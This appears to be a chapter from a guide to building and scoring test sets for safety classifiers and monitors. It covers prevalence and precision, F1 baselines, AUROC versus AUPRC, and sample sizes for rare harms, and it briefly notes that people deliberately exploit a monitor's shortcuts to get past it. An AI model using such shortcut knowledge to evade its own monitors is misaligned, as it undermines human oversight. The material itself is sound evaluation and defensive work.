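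Splits of real data rarely reverse the misleading relations in the training data by accident. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a dataset with controlled shortcuts, contrasts it with the satellite images in WILDS, where the test images come from later years but do not reverse these relations. A medical example shows why the reversal can still matter. Researchers trained a model to find collapsed lungs in chest images, and many of the images with the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. As Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains, a model that looks for the tube can miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A test set of untreated patients would expose this fault, but testing at a second hospital would not if that hospital's images have the same tubes.

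Both sides of the dispute can be right, because they asked different questions. Miller and colleagues asked whether better models stay better under changes that occurred in practice, and found that they mostly did for the datasets they studied. Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether the same datasets can be used to establish that a model ignores shortcuts. Their argument does not include an estimate of how often a deployed system will meet a reversed shortcut. A company whose future traffic resembles domain A would lose accuracy by choosing the monitor that judges content. For a safety monitor, however, domain B is the safer assumption, because people look for the monitor's shortcuts and reverse them on purpose.

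When models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the absence of a line is weaker evidence than its presence. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the two accuracies move in opposite directions. A builder who sees no line should therefore check the labels before concluding that the benchmark tests for shortcuts. A line can also result from averaging over groups of items that behave differently. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of items on which the pattern breaks down. The groups they found had recognisable features in common, which matters because any search through many possible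 groups will turn up some exceptions by chance.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the training methods that did best on one benchmark for shortcuts often did poorly on another. They advise practitioners to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. For the company with the monitor, that means building a test set from its own products and keeping some whole sources and the latest weeks out of training. The test set should also include a separately scored group of requests in which the suspected shortcuts would give the wrong answer, such as harmless images that carry the forum's watermark and harmful images that don't.

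## Setting the share of each label

After choosing where the items will come from, builders have to decide what share should carry each label. They can match the shares found in real use, or raise the share of a rare class so that it has enough items to score. The choice greatly affects precision and F1 but not some other measures, so readers can't interpret either score without knowing the shares.

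### Precision when harmful cases are rare

Prevalence is the share of cases in a population that belong to the class of interest, which for the monitor means harmful requests. Suppose that N requests arrive and that a share *p* of them is harmful. With recall *r*, the monitor makes *p* × *r* × N correct flags. With false positive rate *f*, it also makes (1 − *p*) × *f* × N wrong ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

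precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The next table applies this to 100,000 requests and the invented monitor, with its recall of 90% and false positive rate of 2%.

| Invented prevalence | Harmful requests | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 97.8% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83.3% |
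| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. On the balanced test set almost every flag is correct, but at a prevalence of 0.1% the company's reviewers would have to read about 23 flagged requests to find one that is harmful.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio of correct to wrong flags, which equals prevalence / (1 − prevalence) multiplied by recall / false positive rate. For the monitor, recall / false positive rate is 45. When harm is rare, a tenfold fall in prevalence cuts the ratio of correct to wrong flags about tenfold. Recall can only rise from 90% to 100%, so the false positive rate also has to fall about tenfold to keep the ratio the same. At 90% recall, for half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 0.9% at a prevalence of 1%, and 0.09% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

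Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, apply the same arithmetic to defences against callers who use a synthetic voice or face to impersonate someone. They propose four measures: the share of attacks that fail before the victim complies, the share of legitimate interactions left undisturbed, precision at a stated base rate, and how quickly the defence intervenes. In their hypothetical deployment of 100,000 interactions, a defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions pass. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, 8.3% at 0.1% and 0.9% at 0.01%. If the defence let 99.9% of legitimate interactions pass, its precision at 0.1% would rise to 47.4%, but more than half of its interventions would still disturb legitimate callers.

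These figures are illustrative, not measured. Since base rates are rarely known exactly, Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, and separately for kinds of interaction with different base rates. They add that applying a defence only to high-value decisions, such as large transfers, can raise the base rate. Whether a given precision is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A bank may well accept ten needless calls back to customers for each fraud it stops, but few people would accept a telephone service that cut off ten ordinary calls for each fraudulent one.

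### Which measures change with the share

The company could score the same monitor on test sets with three different shares of harmful requests. Apart from chance, it would get these results:

| Invented results | 50% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
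| Precision | 97.8% | 31.3% | 4.3% |
| F1 | 93.8% | 46.4% | 8.2% |
| Average precision | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy of a rule that never flags | 50.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| F1 of a rule that always flags | 66.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Recall, the false positive rate and AUROC stay the same, because none of them depends on how many items each class has. The other measures mix the two classes in the proportions of the test set. Average precision, for example, takes the precision at the rank of each harmful request, counting from the highest score down, and averages these values. (The table treats a flag as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, like the AUROC calculated earlier.)

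Precision falls sharply as harmful requests become rarer, but accuracy rises, because the monitor classifies most harmless requests correctly and there are more of them. When 1% or 0.1% of requests are harmful, the monitor is still less accurate than a rule that never flags anything. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example with 679 lung nodules, 357 malignant and 322 benign. A simple model classified about 75% of each kind correctly. If only one nodule in a hundred were malignant, the model would flag almost one person in four for more tests, and by the formula about 3% of the people flagged would have a malignant nodule. A rule that labels every nodule benign would be 99% accurate in the same population.

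F1 has the opposite weakness, since a rule that always answers "positive" scores well when positives are common. Such a rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). On a balanced set its F1 is 0.67, so a score of 0.70 there is a poor result. If 90% of the items are positive, the rule scores 0.95.

Some test sets contain mostly positive items. Cohen and Avidan (2021) note in *Transformaly* that the usual test of anomaly detectors treats one class of images as normal and every other class as anomalous. This gives nine or nineteen anomalies for each normal image, although anomalies are rare in real use. The paper reports AUROC, which this ratio doesn't distort, and adds a second test in which all classes but one are normal.

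A stronger example comes from *Baszta*, a Polish company's report on its own classifier of harmful text. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested the classifier on Gadzi Język, a public set of 520 Polish prompts, of which 505 are labelled "crime" and none is safe. They compared it with Bielik Guard, an established Polish classifier, and tuned the thresholds of both on the same part of the data. On the remaining 333 prompts, Baszta's F1, pooled over five categories of harm, was 0.929, and Bielik Guard's was 0.903. A rule that labels every prompt only as "crime" scored 0.910, which is higher than Bielik Guard's score.

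Górski and colleagues report this baseline themselves and conclude that the pooled score is nearly uninformative. Their results for the crime category have a similar problem. On all 520 prompts, an always-positive rule scores 2 × 505 / (520 + 505), or 0.985, and three earlier versions of Baszta have exactly that F1. Górski and colleagues credit synthetic training data with raising one of them from 0.675 to 0.985, but labeling every prompt as crime would have produced the same score. Anyone who publishes an F1 should also report the always-positive F1.

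No measure is right for every dataset, and the choice should take the share of each label into account. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) is a guide to choosing measures for image analysis that a large group of experts developed through repeated rounds of consultation. Its users first describe their problem in a structured "fingerprint", which covers properties such as class imbalance, the size of the structures in the image and what the user most wants to know.

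### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall curves

The monitor's AUROC is 0.94 in all three columns of the table above, although almost all of its flags are wrong when only 0.1% of examples are positive. Many textbooks and papers therefore recommend replacing AUROC with AUPRC when positives are rare. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold, and it is often calculated as average precision.

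McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is wrong. With the help of a language model, they searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of the claim and found that authors often repeat it without a citation or cite papers that don't make it.

Their main argument is a pair of formulas that put the two areas in the same terms. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, and FPR(*t*) the false positive rate with the threshold at *t*. Then:

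AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(*t*) / share of all cases scoring above *t*]

Both areas average false positive rates over the scores of the positive cases. AUPRC also divides each rate by the share of cases that score higher. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there count for more. AUPRC's formula also includes the prevalence, but this is the same for every model tested on the same data. Only the extra weight on mistakes near the top can therefore make the two areas rank models differently.

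For example, a model might rank ten requests by score, highest first, with the two harmful ones second and sixth. A developer can improve the model by moving either harmful request up one place.

| Places of the two harmful requests | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Second and sixth (original) | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| First and sixth | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Second and fifth | 0.75 | 0.45 |

AUROC rises by the same amount either way. Average precision rises much more when the developer corrects the mistake at the top.

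The extra weight near the top can also favour one group of users over another. Suppose positives are much rarer in group A than in group B, and the model's scores are accurate probabilities for group A. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as positives in group A become rarer, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within group B.

They then simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and improved a ranking by repeatedly picking the best of a few random reshuffles. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while picking by AUPRC improved it in the group with more positives and made it worse in the other. On four real datasets, AUPRC favoured the group with more positives where the groups' shares of positives differed more, but the results were mixed where the shares were similar. If harmful requests were much rarer in Spanish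 than in English, a company that chose its monitor by AUPRC might end up with a worse monitor for Spanish.

McDermott and colleagues make a good case that rarity alone shouldn't decide the choice between AUPRC and AUROC. Mistakes among the highest-scoring requests matter most if false alarms are a serious problem, or if reviewers can read only the top few hundred requests a day. AUPRC suits these cases as long as fairness between groups is not a concern. If a missed case is far worse than a false alarm, harmful requests with low scores matter more, and AUPRC gives them little weight. For comparing models with no particular use in mind, McDermott and colleagues prefer AUROC because it treats all mistakes alike.

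The older advice has a sound basis, since a high AUROC does not show how many flags will be correct. Switching to AUPRC fixes this only if the test set has the same prevalence as real use. On the balanced set, the monitor's average precision is 0.93, which gives no more warning of incorrect flags than its AUROC does. AUPRC is also hard to compare across datasets, because a random ranking scores about as high as each dataset's share of positives.

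A company that has already chosen a threshold can use recall and the false positive rate at that threshold, and precision at the expected prevalence, instead of either area. These measures describe what its reviewers will see. For example, the deepfake detector that Miyachi and Uys tested caught 24% of fake videos at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of videos were fake, about 20% of its flags would be correct.

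### Converting a result to another prevalence

An evaluator can measure recall and the false positive rate on a test set with any shares, and then put the expected prevalence into the precision formula. If a paper gives only precision, recall and the share of positives in its test set, the evaluator can first recover the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × share / (1 − share) × (1 − precision) / precision

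For the monitor on the balanced set, this is 0.9 × 1 × 0.0217 / 0.9783, or 2%.

A detector's scores need converting too. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives accurate probabilities for such data, and gives one request a 50% chance of being harmful. If only 1% of real requests are harmful, and the harmful and harmless requests are otherwise like those in the balanced data, the true chance is 1%. A 50% threshold that made sense on the balanced set would be much too low for real requests.

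Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, carried out this conversion for a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. SITO is a set of 2,332 messages and conversations written by language models, about half of them harmful, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. The service's vendor engaged a firm, ImproveIT Solutions, which commissioned and paid for the study. The vendor gave free access to the service and its testing software, and could correct factual errors in the paper, but it had no editorial control. These are the results for English:

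| Harm | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on the test set | Lower bound at 1% prevalence | Lower bound at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 19.5% | 72.7% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 73.4% |
| Recruitment of money mules | 94.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 61.8% |
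| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 98.1% | 11.9% | 59.9% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 8.3% | 49.9% |

The lower bounds are deliberately pessimistic. Tuzhykov calculated them from the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for recall and the top of the interval for the false positive rate. For the three harms with any false positives, the observed rates give a precision of 18% to 36% at 1% prevalence. For the other three, precision was 100% on the test set but could be 20% in use. The service wrongly flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless messages for each of these harms, but with so few messages the true false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. When harm is rare, a test therefore needs many harmless items as well as enough harmful ones. By the same method, an evaluator would need about 3,800 harmless messages with no false positives to bring that limit down to 0.1%.

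### When the conversion fails

The conversion works only under pure label shift, where the proportions of the classes change but the kinds of cases within each class do not. Le Folgoc and colleagues distinguish two ways a sample can differ from its population. In label-based sampling, the collector picks cases by label alone, for example by drawing equal numbers of malignant and benign nodules at random. In feature-based sampling, the collector picks cases by some other property, such as age. The precision formula corrects only for label-based sampling.

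Many balanced datasets change both the proportions of the labels and the kinds of cases within each label. Le Folgoc and colleagues describe clinicians who build a balanced dataset by hand and leave out cases that seem trivial or ambiguous. If they leave out ambiguous benign nodules, the measured false positive rate will be too low, and adjusting for the true prevalence won't correct it.

A dataset's harmless items can also be harder to classify than those in real traffic. About 69% of SITO's harmless messages either share a topic with the harmful ones, such as a bank's genuine warning, or copy most of a harmful message without the part that makes it harmful. In the main run, the service wrongly flagged 10 of the 171 near-copies and 8 of the 624 messages on the same topic, but none of the 358 others. Tuzhykov therefore considers the precision figures too low for ordinary traffic and too high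 for platforms where people mostly discuss money, dating or games. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about legitimate calls that a tester has deliberately made suspicious, and want precision to be calculated from a pass rate that reflects normal traffic.

Baszta shows how far the false positive rate can move. With its thresholds unchanged, the classifier flagged these shares of the negative items in five sets:

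| Source of the negative items | What they are | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data | Safe text | 5.5% |
| KLEJ CBD | Posts without cyberbullying | 10.2% |
| HateCheck-PL | Non-hateful sentences that resemble hate speech | 33.4% |
| PolyGuard-PL | Harmless prompts, mostly machine-translated | 35.7% |
| BAN-PL | Posts that moderators left online, many of them full of swearing | 85.5% |

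(For KLEJ CBD and HateCheck-PL, only flags for hate counted.) With an assumed recall of 90% and a prevalence of 1%, the lowest of these false positive rates gives a precision of 14%, and the highest gives 1%. Bielik Guard wrongly flagged only 23.0% of the posts in BAN-PL, so they are not impossible to classify. Baszta was trained to detect harmful language, while the labels in BAN-PL record whether a moderator removed the post. The false positive rate depends on both the detector and the negative items, so a report should always describe the negatives.

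Positive items can differ in kind too. SITO's harmful messages include some by perpetrators, some by victims and some by third parties reporting what is happening to someone else. The service caught 95.1%, 89.9% and 63.6% of them respectively, for a total of 91.1%. On a platform where half the harmful messages came from perpetrators and half from third parties, recall would be about 79%. (Tuzhykov sent the reports without the settings that the service offers for such messages, so these results may understate what it can do.)

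If the test set records the type of every item, an evaluator can correct for a mix that differs from real traffic. The overall false positive rate is the sum, over all types, of each type's rate multiplied by its share of real harmless traffic. Recall is calculated the same way with harmful traffic. This requires enough items of each type. The service flagged none of SITO's 99 everyday messages about unrelated topics, but a sample of 99 can't rule out a false positive rate of 3.7%. Such messages probably make up most of the traffic on an ordinary platform, so this uncertainty would outweigh what the difficult ones show.

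### Polish classifiers on real traffic and on enriched sets

The same detectors are rarely tested on both real traffic and enriched sets, but two teams have together done this for Polish. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) compared their classifier with others on prompts from real users. Górski and colleagues later ran several of the same systems on public test sets.

| | Real user prompts | PolyGuard-PL | Gadzi Język |
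|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful items | A few per cent | 43.7% | 100% |
| What the figures are | Precision | F1, then false positive rate | Recall |
| Bielik Guard (small version) | 77.7% | 0.475, 19.7% | 67.5% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 31.6% | 0.816, 7.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (smallest version) | 11.4% | 0.766, 8.5% | 98.5% |

Bielik Guard is far ahead on real prompts and last on both enriched sets. Górski and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different shares of harmful text, and conclude that neither table justifies calling one system better without qualification. Their conclusion is sound, but prevalence can't be the whole explanation. On PolyGuard-PL, HerBERT-PL-Guard had a lower false positive rate than Bielik Guard, and the F1 scores imply that it also had higher recall, about 75% against 39%. A system with a lower false positive rate and higher recall has higher precision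 at every prevalence. At a prevalence of 3%, the PolyGuard-PL error rates would give a precision of about 25% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 6% for Bielik Guard, but the order on real prompts was the reverse.

The items, labels and thresholds must therefore account for much of the difference. PolyGuard-PL consists largely of machine translations, and its labels follow the scheme HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained on. On real prompts, Wróbel and colleagues judged each system by its own list of harms. They used Bielik Guard's default threshold, while Górski and colleagues fitted new thresholds for it on other data. Each of these differences is a reason to doubt a conversion between the two sets, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

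Two versions of Bielik Guard allow a cleaner comparison, because Wróbel and colleagues trained both on the same data. They attribute the difference between the versions to a corrected threshold for the crime category. On real prompts, the newer version had higher precision (77.65% against 67.27%), but on Gadzi Język the older one had a higher F1 (0.817 against 0.712).

The sample of user prompts had 3,000 items, and the published percentages match 66 correct flags out of 85 for the newer version and 74 out of 110 for the older. So the older version found eight more harmful prompts but raised 17 more false alarms. Many companies would accept the extra false alarms to catch more prompts about serious crime. Precision alone makes the newer version look plainly better, and the published comparison on user prompts doesn't include recall.

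The mix of labels also matters when a developer sets thresholds. Górski and colleagues first fitted Baszta's thresholds on part of Gadzi Język, where flagging everything costs almost nothing because there is no safe text. The resulting classifier flagged every safe text they tried as crime. After they refitted the thresholds on data that was 38% safe, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but its F1 on Gadzi Język, averaged over the five categories, fell from 0.700 to 0.496. (Thresholds can also stop working later, if unsafe cases become rarer in use.)

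### Weighting each harm by how often users ask for it

Prevalence matters for missed cases as well as for false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, the invented monitor misses 10% of the harmful requests, or one in every 1,000 requests of any kind. Yu and colleagues, in their review of safety benchmarks, propose a calculation of this kind for AI assistants that refuse harmful requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

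Benchmarks usually report a refusal rate for each type of harm, as if users asked for all types equally often. To show the difference that prevalence makes, Yu and colleagues took Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of the four results in their table don't follow from the formula.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result, per 1,000 queries | Recalculated, per 1,000 queries |
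|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1.2 | 9.0 |

The printed figures for violence and sexual content are what the formula gives if the two prevalences are swapped. If the prevalences are in the right rows, the model fails to refuse about 1.5 requests about violence and about 9 requests for sexual content per 1,000 queries. The error reverses the order of the two largest risks, but the general argument still holds, because about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones get through even though the model refuses them more often.

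The formula has the same limits as the conversion of precision. It assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble what users ask, but people who want something harmful may rephrase a request until it works. It also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, even if it's harmless, and doesn't account for how serious each failure is. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "empirical rate" rather than a "probability", because "probability" suggests that the result applies beyond the prompts in the test.

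A second example is an estimate of how often American teenagers get poor responses from chatbots in conversations about suicide attempts. Two models gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%, but the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times larger for one of them, mainly because many more teenagers use its maker's chatbot. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about how many teenagers use each service and how often.

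### Natural, balanced and enriched test sets

These calculations suggest different uses for three kinds of test set:

| Test set | Shares of the labels | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | As in real use | Precision, false positive rate and the reviewers' workload | It contains few cases of a rare class |
| Balanced | Equal | Estimating recall and the false positive rate with similar margins of error | Precision, F1 and accuracy don't carry over to real use |
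| Enriched | Raised for a rare class | Recall for rare or dangerous kinds of case | The extra cases may differ in kind from real ones |

A natural sample of 2,000 requests at 1% prevalence would contain only about 20 harmful ones, too few to estimate recall well. A balanced sample can include enough harmful requests, but estimating how often a flag will be correct then requires a separate estimate of prevalence. Builders with enough resources should therefore keep both a natural set and a balanced set.

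*Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (Gan, Barlow and colleagues, 2026) uses two test sets to evaluate language models that work out from epilepsy clinic letters how often a patient has seizures. The natural test set has 300 real letters, and two senior clinicians checked the labels. The frequency is unknown in 163 of the letters, so a program that always answers "unknown" is right 54% of the time. The second test set has 150 of the same letters, selected to make the classes as even as possible. Only 25 of these are "unknown", so the same program is right 17% of the time.

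The balanced set better tests whether a model can read a seizure frequency, while the larger natural set better indicates how many letters it will get right in a clinic. But selecting from existing letters can't fill a class that has few of them. The natural set had only two letters for patients with exactly one seizure every six months, and the balanced set has one. The balance also depends on how finely the classes are divided. With the frequencies grouped into "frequent" and "infrequent", 71 of the 150 letters in the balanced set are "frequent". Every letter in the balanced set is also in the natural set, so agreement between the two scores is not independent confirmation.

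The company with the monitor could divide the work in a similar way. It could estimate the prevalence and the false positive rate from a large random sample of its traffic, estimate recall from an enriched set of harmful requests, and combine the three with the precision formula. As a check, reviewers could label every request that the monitor flags in one week, which measures precision directly. If the two results disagreed, the harmful requests in the enriched set would be the first thing to examine, since real users may ask for different things. Labelling flagged requests can't replace the enriched set because it doesn't include the requests that the monitor missed.

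### Describing imbalance among many classes

With two classes, one percentage describes the shares completely. With more, builders commonly use two summary measures. The imbalance ratio is the number of items in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. Normalised entropy uses the share P of every class and the number of classes *k*:

H = −(sum of P × ln P over all classes) / ln *k*

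It equals 1 if all classes are the same size, and approaches 0 as one class takes over the whole set.

The imbalance ratio and entropy can rank datasets differently. Suppose one dataset has nine classes of 100 items each and a tenth with a single item. Its imbalance ratio is 100, but its entropy is 0.96 because nine of its ten classes are the same size. Another dataset has one class of 100 items and nine classes of 10 items each. Its ratio is only 10, but its entropy is 0.75 because one class makes up more than half of the set.

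*Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 19 medical image datasets. Bone Marrow, a set of cell images in 13 classes, has the largest imbalance ratio, about 717 to 1, but its entropy is 0.84. DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, has a ratio of only 59 to 1 but an entropy of 0.58. Doerrich and colleagues explain that the ratio depends only on the largest and smallest classes, while entropy reflects every class.

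The ratio also depends on how the builder defines the classes. *DDxBasis* (2026) uses the same collection of bone marrow images with 21 classes instead of 13. The largest class has 29,424 images and the smallest has 8, a ratio of about 3,700 to 1. A short table of the number of items in each class avoids this problem.

Builders of datasets with many classes also have to choose how to average the scores. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common classes dominate it, and the always-crime rule could reach 0.910 on Gadzi Język. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, and the same rule scores only 0.197.

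Macro F1 is unstable when some classes have very few examples. Only four prompts in Gadzi Język are labelled "vulgar", yet they account for a fifth of the macro score. When Górski and colleagues compared Baszta with Bielik Guard on macro F1, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 26 points in Bielik Guard's favour to 5 points in Baszta's. Gan and colleagues chose micro F1 as their main measure because of this instability, although more than half of their natural test set belongs to one class.

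Balanced accuracy, the average of each class's recall, doesn't depend on each class's share of the dataset, but small classes make it unstable. With eight images in a class, a single mistake changes that class's recall by 12.5 percentage points, and no other way of averaging can make up for the missing images.

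## Collecting enough rare cases

If 0.1% of the requests in the invented example are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 requests will include only about 10 harmful ones. Whether the monitor flags nine of them or all ten, the company can't tell if the monitor's recall is closer to 75% or 95%.

### How many harmful requests a claim needs

A monitor that misses nothing in a sample may still miss some requests in use. If its true miss rate is *p*, and the harmful requests are independent draws, the chance that it catches all of *n* harmful requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

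(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the company needs to test about 300 harmful requests with no misses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would have to label about 300,000 random requests to find them, which would take 5,000 hours at one minute per request.

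Even 300 harmful requests are enough only if the monitor misses none of them. A single miss raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would then need about 470 requests to support the same claim. Even a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 300 harmful requests without a miss only 22% of the time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests of whether AI models give harmful answers. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. But a model that answers one such prompt in 1,000 harmfully would still have a 59% chance of passing. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, compared with 299 for a model that answers one in 100 harmfully. Kaur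 concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

These numbers assume independent prompts. Suppose testers write 30 prompts and use a language model to paraphrase each into ten versions. A monitor that misses one version will often miss the others. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items in each family and ρ is the correlation of results within a family. With ten versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 prompts are then worth about 158 independent ones, and the limit on the miss rate is about 1.9% instead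 of 1%. (Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for published figures.)

When the monitor does miss something, most people calculate the interval as the observed share *s* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). This works badly in small samples. For nine catches out of ten it runs from 71% to 109%, and for ten out of ten it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

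[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence

If the monitor catches all ten harmful requests in a sample of ten, this interval runs from 72% to 100%. The next table compares the two intervals when the monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests in the sample.

| Harmful requests | Caught | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Random requests needed at 0.1% prevalence |
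|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 27 | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 270 | 87% to 93% | 86% to 93% | 300,000 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer items. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong results. Kaur prefers the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider wider than necessary. For a safety claim, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is slightly too narrow, but having more than ten cases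 matters much more than the choice of interval.

### Oversampling rare strata and weighting them back

Builders can avoid most of the labelling if they recognise a rare kind of request before anyone labels it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of requests hide their text inside an image, and that the monitor decides wrongly on 40% of these and on 2% of all others. Its overall error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or 2.38%. A program that detects writing in images could sort the traffic into two strata, and the company could draw as many requests as it likes from each. If it drew equal numbers and counted mistakes without weighting each stratum by its share of traffic, it would report an error rate of 21%.

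The remedy is to multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of real traffic and add the results, as with the types of message in SITO. The estimate has this variance:

variance = sum over strata of (share² × error rate × (1 − error rate) / items labelled in the stratum)

The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The company could divide 2,000 labels between the two strata in several ways:

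| Way of dividing the labels | Ordinary requests | Text hidden in images | Margin for overall error (points) | Margin for the rare stratum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 1,980 | 20 | ±0.65 | ±21 |
| Smallest overall margin (Neyman allocation) | 1,932 | 68 | ±0.63 | ±12 |
| 300 for the rare stratum | 1,700 | 300 | ±0.66 | ±5.5 |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.86 | ±3.0 |

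Moving 280 labels to the rare stratum hardly affects the overall margin, but it cuts the rare stratum's margin to about a quarter of its previous size. The third row is therefore a good choice for most purposes. The weights need as much care as the labels because they also affect the overall error rate, which would be 2.76% if hidden text actually made up 2% of traffic.

Recall is harder to estimate this way, because the missed harmful requests are scattered among those the monitor didn't flag. In 100,000 requests at a prevalence of 0.1%, the monitor catches 90 harmful requests and misses 10, which are among about 97,900 unflagged requests. If the company labels every flagged request and a random tenth of the rest, it should find one missed request on average, and each one it finds counts as ten in the estimate. It would estimate recall at 100% if it found none and 82% if it found two, while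 the true recall is 90%.

The company could label more of the requests that the monitor nearly flagged. Importance sampling allows this by giving each item its own known chance of selection and weighting its result by the inverse of that chance. The estimate is unbiased as long as every item that might be an error has some chance of selection. But poor guesses about which items are errors make the estimate unstable, because an error with a very small chance of selection gets a huge weight if it is selected.

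In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined importance sampling with strata and tested the combination on six datasets. They divided labels in proportion to the size of each stratum, because Neyman allocation requires error rates that nobody knows before labelling. With 100 labels from a set of handwritten digits, the mean squared error of their estimate was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. On breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but importance sampling with strata did better. On another set of digits, adding strata made importance sampling less efficient. A large gain isn't certain, but the method takes little effort to try on data that already has labels.

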